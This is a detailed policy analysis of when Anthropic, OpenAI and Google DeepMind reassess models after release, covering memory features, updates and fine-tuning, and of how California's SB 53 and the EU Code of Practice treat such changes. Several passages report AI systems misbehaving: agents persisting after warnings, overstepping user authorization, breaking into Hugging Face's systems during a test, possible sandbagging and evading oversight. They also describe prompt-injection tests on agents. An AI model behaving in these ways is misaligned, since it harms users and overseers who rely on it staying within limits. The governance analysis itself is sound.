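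The case against version 3 is more about what happens after a report. GovAI recounts that the original policy required a pause if protections were inadequate. A Risk Report does not automatically lead to a pause. Axios noted that when Anthropic raised its misalignment estimate in August, it did not slow development broadly.

This is a real loss if Anthropic would have kept the old promise under pressure. But for changes after release, a rule about pausing helps only if the company first notices that a system has become more dangerous. A regular report on every public model could be a good way to notice this if Anthropic tested the models as people actually use them, though version 3.4 lets Anthropic decide whether to test them that way.

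### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no specific security incident or concern had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic made the announcement while facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, which *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes as once its closest ally.

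As described, both measures apply to new models. That description doesn't cover a memory feature or a new tool for a released model, and it probably doesn't cover a routine update to the model's weights. A large update is harder to classify, because Anthropic could present it as either a new advanced model or another version of an existing one.

The pause does not seem to result from any trigger in the policy. Amodei calls Anthropic's recent steps voluntary and unilateral, and still opposes stopping or pausing AI development as a whole. The policy commits Anthropic to delays only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. Since version 3.1, the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances.

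Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. This less prominent measure may matter more for reassessment. It gives staff some time to examine the model first, but it does not guarantee that the public will see an analysis by then. If Anthropic determined on the first day that the model posed significantly greater risks, it could start using the model for this work 16 days before the off-cycle analysis was due.

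## OpenAI: new and updated "covered deployments"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires testing when the company makes a "covered deployment" but sets no regular interval for it, so a model that OpenAI released once and never changed would not need another test. Anthropic, by contrast, has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months even if its models stay the same.

Section 3.2 of OpenAI's framework defines a "covered deployment" as any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless a Safeguards Report already addresses the risks of that threshold. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that lists the ways a system could cause severe harm, matches each one with a protection, and assesses how well the protections work and how much risk remains.

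### The three conditions

There are six thresholds, High and Critical in each of the framework's three areas. The framework covers a deployment if all of these conditions hold for at least one of them:

| Condition | What OpenAI has to judge |
|---|---|
| The deployment is new or updated | Whether a particular change counts as an update; section 3.2 does not define "deployment" |
| It has a plausible chance of reaching the threshold | How likely "plausible" is; there is no probability, test score or compute figure |
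| No existing Safeguards Report addresses the threshold's risks | Whether a report on an earlier system still fits this one |

OpenAI then runs its automated evaluations before deployment and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the system has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper tests.

"A plausible chance" is a fairly cautious standard, because OpenAI only has to think that a system might reach a threshold. Anthropic's "significantly more capable" standard compares a model with earlier ones, whereas OpenAI's thresholds stay fixed from one release to the next. A small update to a model just below High could therefore require testing, while a large improvement to a weak model might not. Fixed thresholds also make it harder to avoid testing by releasing a series of small updates. If the company in the example followed OpenAI's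 framework, it would have to consider everything W₂ can do, even if W₂ is only slightly more capable than W₁.

The weakness is that somebody has to judge the chance before testing. They can use forecasts and results from earlier versions, but if the forecast is too low, there may be no test to correct it.

The network manager's notes do not meet the first condition, because the company deploys nothing as they accumulate. OpenAI separately promises that if it finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. This promise does not depend on a new deployment, so it might still apply. It would apply if OpenAI learned that people were using saved notes to get around its filters, but not if the notes had only made the model more capable.

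### OpenAI's four examples

The simplest of OpenAI's four examples of covered deployments is every frontier model it plans to release externally. W₀, the model the example company released in January, would qualify if it was among the most capable models of its time.

OpenAI also includes any agentic system that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", even if only its own staff use it. An agentic system takes actions over many steps, such as browsing websites or running code. This example can apply even when a model's weights haven't changed, because a company can build a much stronger agent around the same model. But the system must substantially advance the frontier, so new software that only made an old model as good as the newest one would not qualify under this example, although the general test might still cover it.

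The example most relevant to memory is a significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model. OpenAI mentions enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding "significant new features". The change must also make the existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable". A new voice for the assistant probably wouldn't affect either report, even if it were important to customers. But a change that looks minor to a product team could remove something that a report relied on.

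Whether memory does this depends on the safety arguments in the report. The framework lists several arguments OpenAI might make that a system is safe. One is that the model can't cause severe harm on its own because it lacks output channels or "mechanisms to persist sufficiently to execute the harm". A memory feature is arguably such a mechanism. If the example company's January report had used this argument, the company could hardly keep relying on it after switching on memory later that month. If the report had relied on refusals and monitoring, the company would need to consider whether they still worked when a user spread a dangerous project over many sessions.

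The company might instead have had no Safeguards Report in January, because its tests had shown W₀ to be well below every threshold. It would then have to decide whether those results still applied to W₀ with memory, which is harder to judge without rerunning the tests. In either case, the question would come up only at launch. Fine-tuning works in much the same way, since the example refers to "enabling" it, not to each model that a customer then trains.

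Finally, OpenAI includes incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The March and May updates would fit this example best. The word "unexpectedly" is awkward, because a company often has to test an update to find out that it is surprisingly capable. Read literally, the example also excludes large planned increases, though these would probably meet the general test anyway.

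For models still in development, OpenAI promises to select "an appropriate checkpoint" for coverage if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release. OpenAI does not say how many checkpoints it will test or how far apart they will be.

### Footnote 6

If OpenAI has determined that a model does not cross a High threshold, models that it distills, fine-tunes or quantizes from that model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", according to a footnote to the example about incremental updates. The exemption does not apply if there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

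This makes sense for a quantized copy, which is usually a little weaker than the original, but it is less safe for fine-tuning, which can add skills. It is not entirely clear whether "safety measures" includes tests or only safeguards, but OpenAI probably means both, because the footnote belongs to a section on what to test.

Suppose the January tests put W₀ below High, and the example company then fine-tuned W₀ into W₁ and W₁ into W₂. The company tested neither new model because nobody had reason to believe that either step was significant, though the two steps together might be. The general test should prevent this, since it depends on how close W₂ is to a fixed threshold, but the company would have to look beyond the latest step to notice the problem.

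The exemption has become less important as models have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document on an August update, treats GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna as High in both biology and cybersecurity, so a fine-tuned version of either would fall outside the exemption in those areas. OpenAI could perhaps still use the exemption for AI self-improvement, where both models were below High.

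### The Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, makes "the final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The group has less authority over safeguards, where it makes recommendations that the company's leadership can reject. A committee of the board oversees the leadership's decisions.

The arrangement makes one group responsible for difficult cases, whereas Anthropic's section on Risk Reports does not. However, someone must first recognize that a case is difficult. Section 3.2 does not say who must bring a new feature to the group, and a product team that saw memory as an ordinary convenience might not raise it.

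OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, along with its decisions and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of test results and recommendations, and can report suspected violations. OpenAI promises to publish its findings for "major deployments", so outsiders may never learn that the group considered a smaller change and decided the framework did not cover it.

### After a model reaches High

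The third condition becomes much harder to meet once OpenAI has treated a model as High and written a Safeguards Report, because the report already addresses the risks of the High threshold. A later change to GPT-5.6 Sol would matter only if it might bring the model to Critical in biology or cybersecurity, or to High in self-improvement, or if it undermined the existing report.

An update could therefore make the model considerably better at helping a novice with a known biological threat without requiring a new assessment, as long as the report still applied. OpenAI can argue that its safeguards are supposed to block such help however good it is. It expects to reuse safeguards often, and says most deployments may need few new ones. But no safeguard is perfect, and a dangerous answer that gets past a filter does more damage when it comes from a better model.

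OpenAI already treats Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the highest threshold in that area, so only a change that weakened the case for its safeguards would count as a covered deployment. A change in who can use the model might do this, because a Safeguards Report can rely partly on restricting access to trusted people. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it through a program for defenders called Daybreak Blue. It faces pressure to widen access because the limits also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Each extension would change the conditions described in the Safeguards Report without changing the model's weights.

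### What OpenAI has assessed in practice

OpenAI has tested some updates more thoroughly than a strict reading of section 3.2 might require. On 6 August 2026, it put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into ChatGPT under the same names, while the July versions stayed in service in ChatGPT Work and in its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI retested the August versions for dangerous capabilities at their maximum reasoning effort, reached the same conclusions as in July, and kept the same safeguards.

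OpenAI tested the next generation somewhat more selectively. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September, and on 22 September OpenAI added an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It tested both, but skipped the Critical-level biology tests for Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High-level test. Skipping those tests saves work at little risk if the weaker model has the same tools as the stronger one.

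OpenAI has also assessed products. In its framework, it refers readers to the system card for Operator, an agent that used a web browser, for more on its capability tests. A more recent case is dots, a line of always-on agents launched on 29 September 2026. Each dot runs on Astra and has its own cloud computer and browser. It handles recurring work, follows up by email or text message, and can delegate tasks to other agents.

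Dots are a good example of changed deployment conditions because they put an existing model in a new product that gives it more time and access. OpenAI wrote a Safeguards Report for them, which informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. It also did a good deal of new testing. In one test, it sent dots 50,000 simulated emails, 16,600 of which contained attacks meant to make them leak information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the attacks succeeded. OpenAI also found that its safeguards blocked 92 percent of exploit-development and red-teaming requests in both the dots software and Codex.

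Two of the other results concern how a system behaves as it runs for longer. OpenAI gave Astra simulated deadlines ranging from four minutes to a year and measured how often it persisted with an action after a warning not to. The rate hardly changed, from 17.2 percent at four minutes to 15 percent at one year. (Astra spent less simulated time on its tasks in the one-year setting, which may explain the small fall.) But a longer task history did seem to matter. When OpenAI placed five related tasks between a dot's first and last task, it flagged 8.6 percent of samples for going beyond what the user had authorized. With ten tasks in between, it flagged 19.7 percent. The violations were moderately severe, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one.

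This is some evidence that a system can behave differently as its history grows, with no change to its weights, but it concerns respect for boundaries rather than dangerous capability. OpenAI reported no new capability tests of dots and carried over Astra's levels of High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity.

That is reasonable for cybersecurity, where Astra was already at the top level. It is more debatable for biology, where a new product could in principle help a model reach Critical. Astra had fallen short of the provisional Critical scores on all four main tests, by a modest margin on one (0.528 against 0.600) and by much more on the others. OpenAI may have judged that the dots software would not close those gaps, but the appendix does not report a test of this. It also does not discuss saved memory as a feature or report tests of a dot that has months of one user's notes.

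### Astra and the Critical threshold

The framework's hardest test so far involved a new model that had not yet been released. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, with the help of tools, it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

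On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the level on 1 September and released Astra two days later.

The evidence was strong but mixed. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI warned that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training. On a newer set that should avoid this problem, it scored 31.5 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for GPT-6 Sol. In a test supervised by experts, with web access, the Codex software and up to 64 subordinate agents, Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual defenses, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.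 Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so. When it announced on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, it still linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to the announcement of the April 2025 version.

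That version also lists a guideline to "halt further development" for Critical models in cybersecurity until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after a separate incident, in which agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August under new requirements, but smaller-scale work continued.

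OpenAI arguably stayed within the framework's text, because it had stronger protections in place before it made the final determination. But it set out those protections in blog posts and one model's system card, and the framework still contains no general Critical standard for assessing a later change to Astra.

### A promised revision and older criticisms

*The Next Web* reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described the existing text as no longer suited to the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI promised only to "evolve" the framework to bring its newer safeguards together and better reflect future models and "the environments in which they operate". That last phrase could include memory and tools, but OpenAI did not elaborate.

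On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its safeguards from training to deployment, including isolated research environments and monitoring after release. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework, so the April 2025 wording on which deployments are covered still applies.

Critics had found that wording too loose from the beginning. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards did not state a level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It was also moderately worried about the thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity. (Another critic, thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, disputed the decision to drop persuasion from the list of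 risks, among other points.)

OpenAI presented the rewritten framework as setting stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The framework requires evidence that each safeguard works and a threshold for how well it should work, but OpenAI chooses that threshold case by case. This makes the rule on changed deployment conditions harder to apply. If a Safeguards Report required a filter to stop 99 percent of dangerous requests, engineers could switch on memory, test the filter again and see whether it still met that threshold. Without such a number, they have to decide whether a report is still "reasonably applicable" when it may never have been clear how much protection the safeguards were supposed to provide.

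## Google DeepMind: "material capability increases" between checkpoints

Google DeepMind repeats its full tests on a released model only if a new version has become more capable in a way that could affect its risks. It decides this with a lighter check after further training. Section 1.3.2 of its framework (version 3.1) mentions new models and new versions of existing ones but not new features, which OpenAI's equivalent rule on covered deployments does mention.

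### The two stages

Google DeepMind promises to carry out its full test, the critical capability assessment, before it first releases a new frontier model to anyone outside Google. Testers run "early warning evaluations", which target specific ways the model could cause harm, and judge how close the model is to the framework's thresholds. Google DeepMind calls the main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and the lower tier Tracked Capability Levels.

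A footnote allows Google DeepMind to skip the assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as a release to a few trusted testers. The company's governance function must first decide that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.

For later versions, the process works like this:

1. A post-training run ends. (Post-training is the training after the main run that shapes a model's skills and behavior.)
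2. Google DeepMind runs a material capability change assessment on various checkpoints. It considers where each one came from, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks.
3. It compares the new version with the last checkpoint that had a critical capability assessment, and looks for "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance".
4. If it finds any, it considers whether they could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. It may run light versions of the early warning evaluations to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds.
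5. If the gains could undermine those reasons, it carries out another critical capability assessment.

The reasons in step 4 depend on the earlier result. If the model was below every threshold, Google DeepMind accepted its risks because the model lacked the necessary abilities, so a gain would matter only if it might bring the model to a threshold. If the model had already reached a threshold, the company relied on safeguards, so a gain would matter if those safeguards might no longer be enough.

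Suppose the company in the example followed this framework and found W₀ well below every threshold in January. The March and May updates would each trigger the lighter check. The company would compare W₂ with W₀, not with W₁, so two modest gains would add up. Anthropic's baseline, by contrast, can move forward each time it publishes a risk analysis.

The glossary is less clear about the baseline. Its one example of a material capability increase is a version "reaching a CCL that the previous version of the model had not reached", which seems to compare W₂ with W₁. Section 1.3.2 is more explicit and presumably takes priority. The example also implies that the lighter check has to detect whether a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, which is the purpose of the full assessment. General benchmarks may be a poor guide if an update mainly improves one dangerous skill. The light early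 warning evaluations would help, but they are optional.

### What counts as the same model

Only a new model automatically gets the full assessment. The rule is that versions are the same model "if their base capabilities stem primarily from the same foundational training run", so W₁ and W₂ are the same model as W₀, whatever the company names them. A replacement trained from scratch would be a new model, even if the company kept the old product name.

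This rule sensibly avoids a full round of tests for every small update, but it works less well if a model gains much of its ability after the foundational run. Because the rule concerns *base* capabilities, the amount of later training does not seem to matter. A company could use as much computation for post-training as for the original run and still have the same model under the rule. The lighter check would apply, but whether to run the full assessment would depend on the company's judgement.

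A new model must also be a frontier model, meaning its general capabilities are close to or exceed those of other Google models. A small model can come from its own foundational run and still not meet this standard. Google DeepMind says it may use the lighter check to decide whether such a model needs the full assessment.

### A feature added to unchanged weights

When the example company switches on memory in late January, it does not trigger the lighter check, because no post-training run has ended. The feature also does not fit Google DeepMind's definition of an external deployment, which is a release of a *model*. The same is true if the company gives W₀ a web browser or more computation for each answer.

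In the glossary, a new "version" seems to mean different weights, so W₀ with memory would not be one. The glossary does not define the word, but it mentions versions alongside checkpoints and identifies both by the training run they came from.

The March update does trigger a check, two months after the feature launched. By then the network manager has notes, but the company would be comparing the benchmark scores of W₁ and W₀. It could run the benchmarks with a full memory, though section 1.3.2 does not require it to. If the company never retrained the model, even this check would not happen.

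### The case for a broader reading

Other parts of the framework support a wider duty. Under Section 1.3, Google DeepMind conducts the whole risk management process "as appropriate", on various checkpoints or versions, "both before and after deployment". The framework's thresholds apply to "models or systems", and a system could include a memory. A model reaches the first-level threshold for accelerating AI research if it "has been used" to speed up progress substantially, which could happen months after release with no change to the weights.

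Once a model has reached a threshold, Google DeepMind assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and may consider "capability improvements after the risk assessment". For a Critical Capability Level, it adds a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. It may revise the assessment and the safety case after release based on post-market monitoring, which includes information about incidents. It sends any material update to a safety case to its governance function for review.

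Together, these passages make it hard to argue that memory is outside the framework. If Google DeepMind learned that saved notes were helping people misuse a model, the framework would give it good grounds for a new assessment. But nearly all of the passages describe what the company may do or will do "as appropriate". The clause on revising safety cases is also part of the process for models that have reached a threshold. A model below every threshold has no safety case to revise, though section 1.3.2 includes post-market monitoring among its more general sources of evidence.

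Monitoring may also miss a gradual change. The network manager's notes could make her assistant much better at working on her systems without causing any incident.

In one firmer commitment, Google DeepMind "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" of misalignment if a model reaches the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level if it can discover and use details of its own deployment and get around basic oversight, so that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. These assessments do not depend on retraining, so they could include a memory feature or a new tool. However, they cover only misalignment, and the framework does not specify how often they must happen.

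### Alert thresholds

Google DeepMind gives no formula for its alert thresholds, which allow for progress between one full assessment and the next, but the idea is roughly:

alert threshold = critical level − (monthly progress × months to the next assessment)

Suppose the critical level is 100 on some scale, new models gain 4 points a month, and the next assessment is three months away. The alert threshold is then 88. A model that scores 85 does not trigger an alert, and its successors should reach no more than 97 before the next assessment. If the assessment instead happens after six months, they could reach 109.

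The threshold therefore depends on an assumption about timing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains that if a frontier model stays below an alert threshold, the company can assume that models developed before "the next regular testing interval" will not reach the critical level. The company says it tests at "a fixed cadence" and whenever it detects a significant jump in capability. The framework does not state this cadence and no longer gives the three-month interval from 2024, so outsiders cannot check whether the buffer is wide enough.

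A buffer based on progress between successive models may also be the wrong size for other changes, such as a new memory feature. It would cover that feature only if the feature added less capability than the months of progress the company had allowed for.

After a model passes an alert threshold, the assumption no longer holds. Google DeepMind then assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, usually with more safeguards. If it finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. In that case, version 3.0 suggested more capability assessments.

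### From version 3.0 to version 3.1

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 in September 2025 and replaced it seven months later. The rules for reassessment changed in several ways:

| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for another full assessment | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | The same, but the gain must also threaten the reasons for accepting the risk |
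| Timing of the lighter check | For example, after a pre-training or post-training run | After a post-training run |
| Baseline for comparison | Not stated | Last checkpoint that had a full assessment |
| End of the duty | When the model is retired or a more capable one is deployed | None stated |

The new second condition narrows the rule. Version 3.0 required a new assessment for any material gain in capability, on the grounds that such a gain might affect Google DeepMind's reasons for accepting the risk. Now the company must reassess only if it also believes that the particular gain could affect those reasons.

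Other changes make the rule stronger. Because the baseline is fixed, small gains add up instead of being dismissed one at a time. Under the old end point, Google DeepMind could stop reassessing a model as soon as it deployed a better one, even if many customers still used the older model. The old wording on timing only gave examples, so it might have been easier to apply to a new feature, but it did not require a check in that case either.

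Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the update an improvement overall, particularly for its new lower tier of thresholds and higher security standard. But it finds the new governance section thin and criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability. The second condition increases that reliance on internal judgement.

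### Recent Gemini releases

Google DeepMind publishes a model card, a short document on a model's design and test results, for each Gemini model. Since November 2025, it has released several versions without a full assessment of their own:

| Model | Date | Full assessment | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Yes, on an earlier version | No material change in the final version |
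| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | No | Less capable than 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Yes | Tested directly |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | No, but extra cyber tests | No material gain over 3.1 Pro in the framework's areas |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | No, but extra cyber tests | No material gain over 3.1 Pro in the framework's areas |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Yes | Tested directly |
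| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | No | No material gain over 3.7 Flash in the framework's areas |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Yes | Tested directly |

The lighter check can matter even for a first release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the company ran its full set of tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons on a similar earlier version, judged that the final version showed no "material capability change", and ran limited extra tests as a precaution. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* then relied on the 3 Pro results, which is reasonable for a weaker model in the same series.

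The decisions on 3.5 and 3.6 Flash were harder, because both models beat 3.1 Pro at some tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) says that the model "excels at agents and coding" but has no material gains in the areas the framework covers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) gives the same reason. But 3.6 Flash scored 49 percent on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, compared with 12 percent for 3.1 Pro. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, it scored 63.9 percent, compared with 42.6 percent for 3.1 Pro. Machine learning research is one of the framework's areas, so the MLE-Bench gain is hard to dismiss as irrelevant, though the model could still be far from a threshold.

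The next full assessment suggests that it did. 3.7 Flash was stronger again on most benchmarks, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model did not reach even the alert threshold for machine learning research. It did reach the alert threshold for the critical level in CBRN, which 3.1 Pro had not. Google DeepMind had done extra testing of 3.5 and 3.6 Flash only in cybersecurity, where earlier models had already passed the alert threshold, so either model might have passed the CBRN alert threshold unnoticed. The practical risk was probably small, because even 3.7 Flash remained below the critical level.

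The company also ruled out the lower, tracked level for 3.7 Flash. This is slightly odd for a model close enough to the critical level to raise an alert, although the two levels may involve different scenarios.

Google DeepMind assessed 3.1 Pro in February, before this tracked level existed. It added the level in April, and then released 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, relying on the February results. The model cards for those two models rule out only the Critical Capability Levels. Under section 1.3.2, a change in the model can lead to a new assessment, but a change in the thresholds does not.

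Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relies on a more recent baseline, 3.7 Flash. That model came out on 13 August, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, so its results were less than seven weeks old. But it had reached the alert thresholds in both CBRN and cybersecurity, so there was less margin for missing a capability gain. For 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind refers to "assessments" that found no material gain. It does not mention the extra cyber tests it reported for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, though the assessments may have included something similar.

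3.8 Flash also did 5.4 percentage points worse than 3.7 Flash on an automated multilingual safety test. Reviewers found that the failures were overwhelmingly false positives or not serious. Still, the lighter check measures gains in capability, so a version that became easier to misuse without becoming more capable would not need a full assessment.

In 2025, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". A critic objected that fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from the model they come from. Google DeepMind has since done somewhat better than it said it would by publishing a separate framework report for 3.7 Flash within the Gemini 3 family.

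In its full evaluation of 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind concentrated on Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation to answer. In cybersecurity, this mode did considerably worse than the ordinary one once testers allowed for its cost. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had raised more concern because Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that it had reached the critical level for CBRN. The company later concluded that it had not. Google DeepMind is evidently willing to test a new way of running a model as well as its weights, even though section 1.3.2 does not make this a separate trigger.

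### Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind covered Argon, the first model of a new generation, at much greater length. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the critical levels for CBRN, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and against the tracked levels where they exist. It also covers outside testing and, for CBRN, the possibility that the model deliberately underperformed. The company found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, although some parts of the work are becoming automated.

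Google released Argon in stages, which makes it harder to say when the assessment was due. Cybersecurity defenders got the model first, as Riley (2026) reported on 30 September in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. General release followed on 13 October, when *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. The September release was external, so Google DeepMind needed either to have finished the critical capability assessment by then or to have used the exception for low-risk deployments. The report's October date does not show which it did.

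The report's section on monitoring after launch and enforcement against accounts is less than a page long. No heading in its chapters on safeguards and misuse mentions memory, personalization or later updates, though the company may discuss them under broader headings such as elicitation.

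## The versions written for regulators in California and the European Union

California and the EU now require developers of the most powerful models to manage severe risks and document how they do it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are therefore no longer governed only by their voluntary policies when deciding whether to reassess a model. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document for regulators, while Google kept a single framework. These texts matter for a system that changes after release if they require a new assessment where the voluntary policies don't.

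California's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In the EU, the AI Act sets the legal duties, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to meet them. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, EU regulators will assume that companies following the Code comply with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the Code's signatories.

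California's SB 53 sets a far lower threshold for harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the law, a risk can be catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A change after release could therefore matter under the law even if its potential harm fell well short of what OpenAI defines as severe.

### California's "substantially modified" models

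A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". In this report, a large developer must summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

SB 53 requires each large developer's framework to describe how the company "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures", but does not define "substantially modified". Each company therefore sets its own threshold for disclosing changes after release. From 2027, a state department will recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers, but that review need not consider what counts as a substantial modification.

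Also, the duty is to disclose assessments, not to conduct them. If the example company decided that W₂ was substantially modified, it would have to summarize the assessments its framework had called for, however few those were.

SB 53 leaves unclear whether switching on memory creates a modified version of W₀. It defines an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could include a database of notes. But its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "combination with other software", which suggests that the surrounding software is separate from the model. This narrower reading, which excludes the surrounding software, seems more natural, and nothing in the law prevents a company from adopting it.

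The law is more precise about compute. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also reads this as a cumulative total. Suppose the example company used 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train W₀, another 3 × 10²⁵ for the March update and 2 × 10²⁵ for the May update:

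total = (6 + 3 + 2) × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶

W₂ would then be a frontier model, although W₀ and W₁ were not. The law counts actual operations, so a more efficient algorithm does not raise the total, whereas it did under the companies' old rules on effective compute. Memory adds nothing to the total under either method. Fine-tuning by customers doesn't appear to count, since the law refers to modifications that "the developer" applies.

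This threshold determines which models the law covers, not how often a company must reassess them. Once W₂ has passed it, further training does not change its status. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's voluntary framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". A small model could therefore fall outside the legal document and still need testing under the Preparedness Framework.

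SB 53 sets an interval for reporting on risk only for models a company uses internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### The EU rule on updating a model report

The EU Code requires considerably more. Before a company puts a model on the EU market, it must prepare a Safety and Security Model Report for the European AI Office. In the report, the company must justify why the model's risks are acceptable and list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold.

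The company must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the company listed in advance has come about.
- A material change has occurred, or is coming, in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances. The Code mentions "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". (Propensities are behavioral tendencies, affordances are what a model's surroundings allow it to do, and inference compute is the computation it uses to answer.)
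- The model's use, or its "integrations into AI systems", have changed or will change materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate. For example, testing methods may have improved a great deal.

The examples include tools but not scaffolding or memory, though both fit the rule fairly easily. Scaffolding is a large part of how a company integrates a model into a system, and a memory feature lets the model use information it could not reach before. The change would have to be material, but the company could hardly argue that the rule applies only to new weights.

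The network manager's notes could count too, because the rule applies when capabilities or use "have changed", even though nobody at the company decides to add the notes. But the company needs reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has failed, and it may never have them if it never tests the assistant with months of notes.

The company must base each update to the report on a full round of risk assessment and mitigation. For a "deliberate change to a model", it must finish both the assessment and the update before it makes the change available. In other cases, it should finish within a reasonable time after it learns of the problem that calls for the update.

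If the example company followed the Code, it would have to consider memory before the launch in late January. If the feature materially undermined the January justification, the company would also have to do the assessment before the launch. The Code's examples treat access to tools as something that can change a model's capabilities, which counts against the objection that a new database is not a change to the *model*.

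The Code also sets a minimum interval. For its most capable models on the market, a company must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months unless one of three exceptions applies:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report or update.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model for every risk the company has identified.

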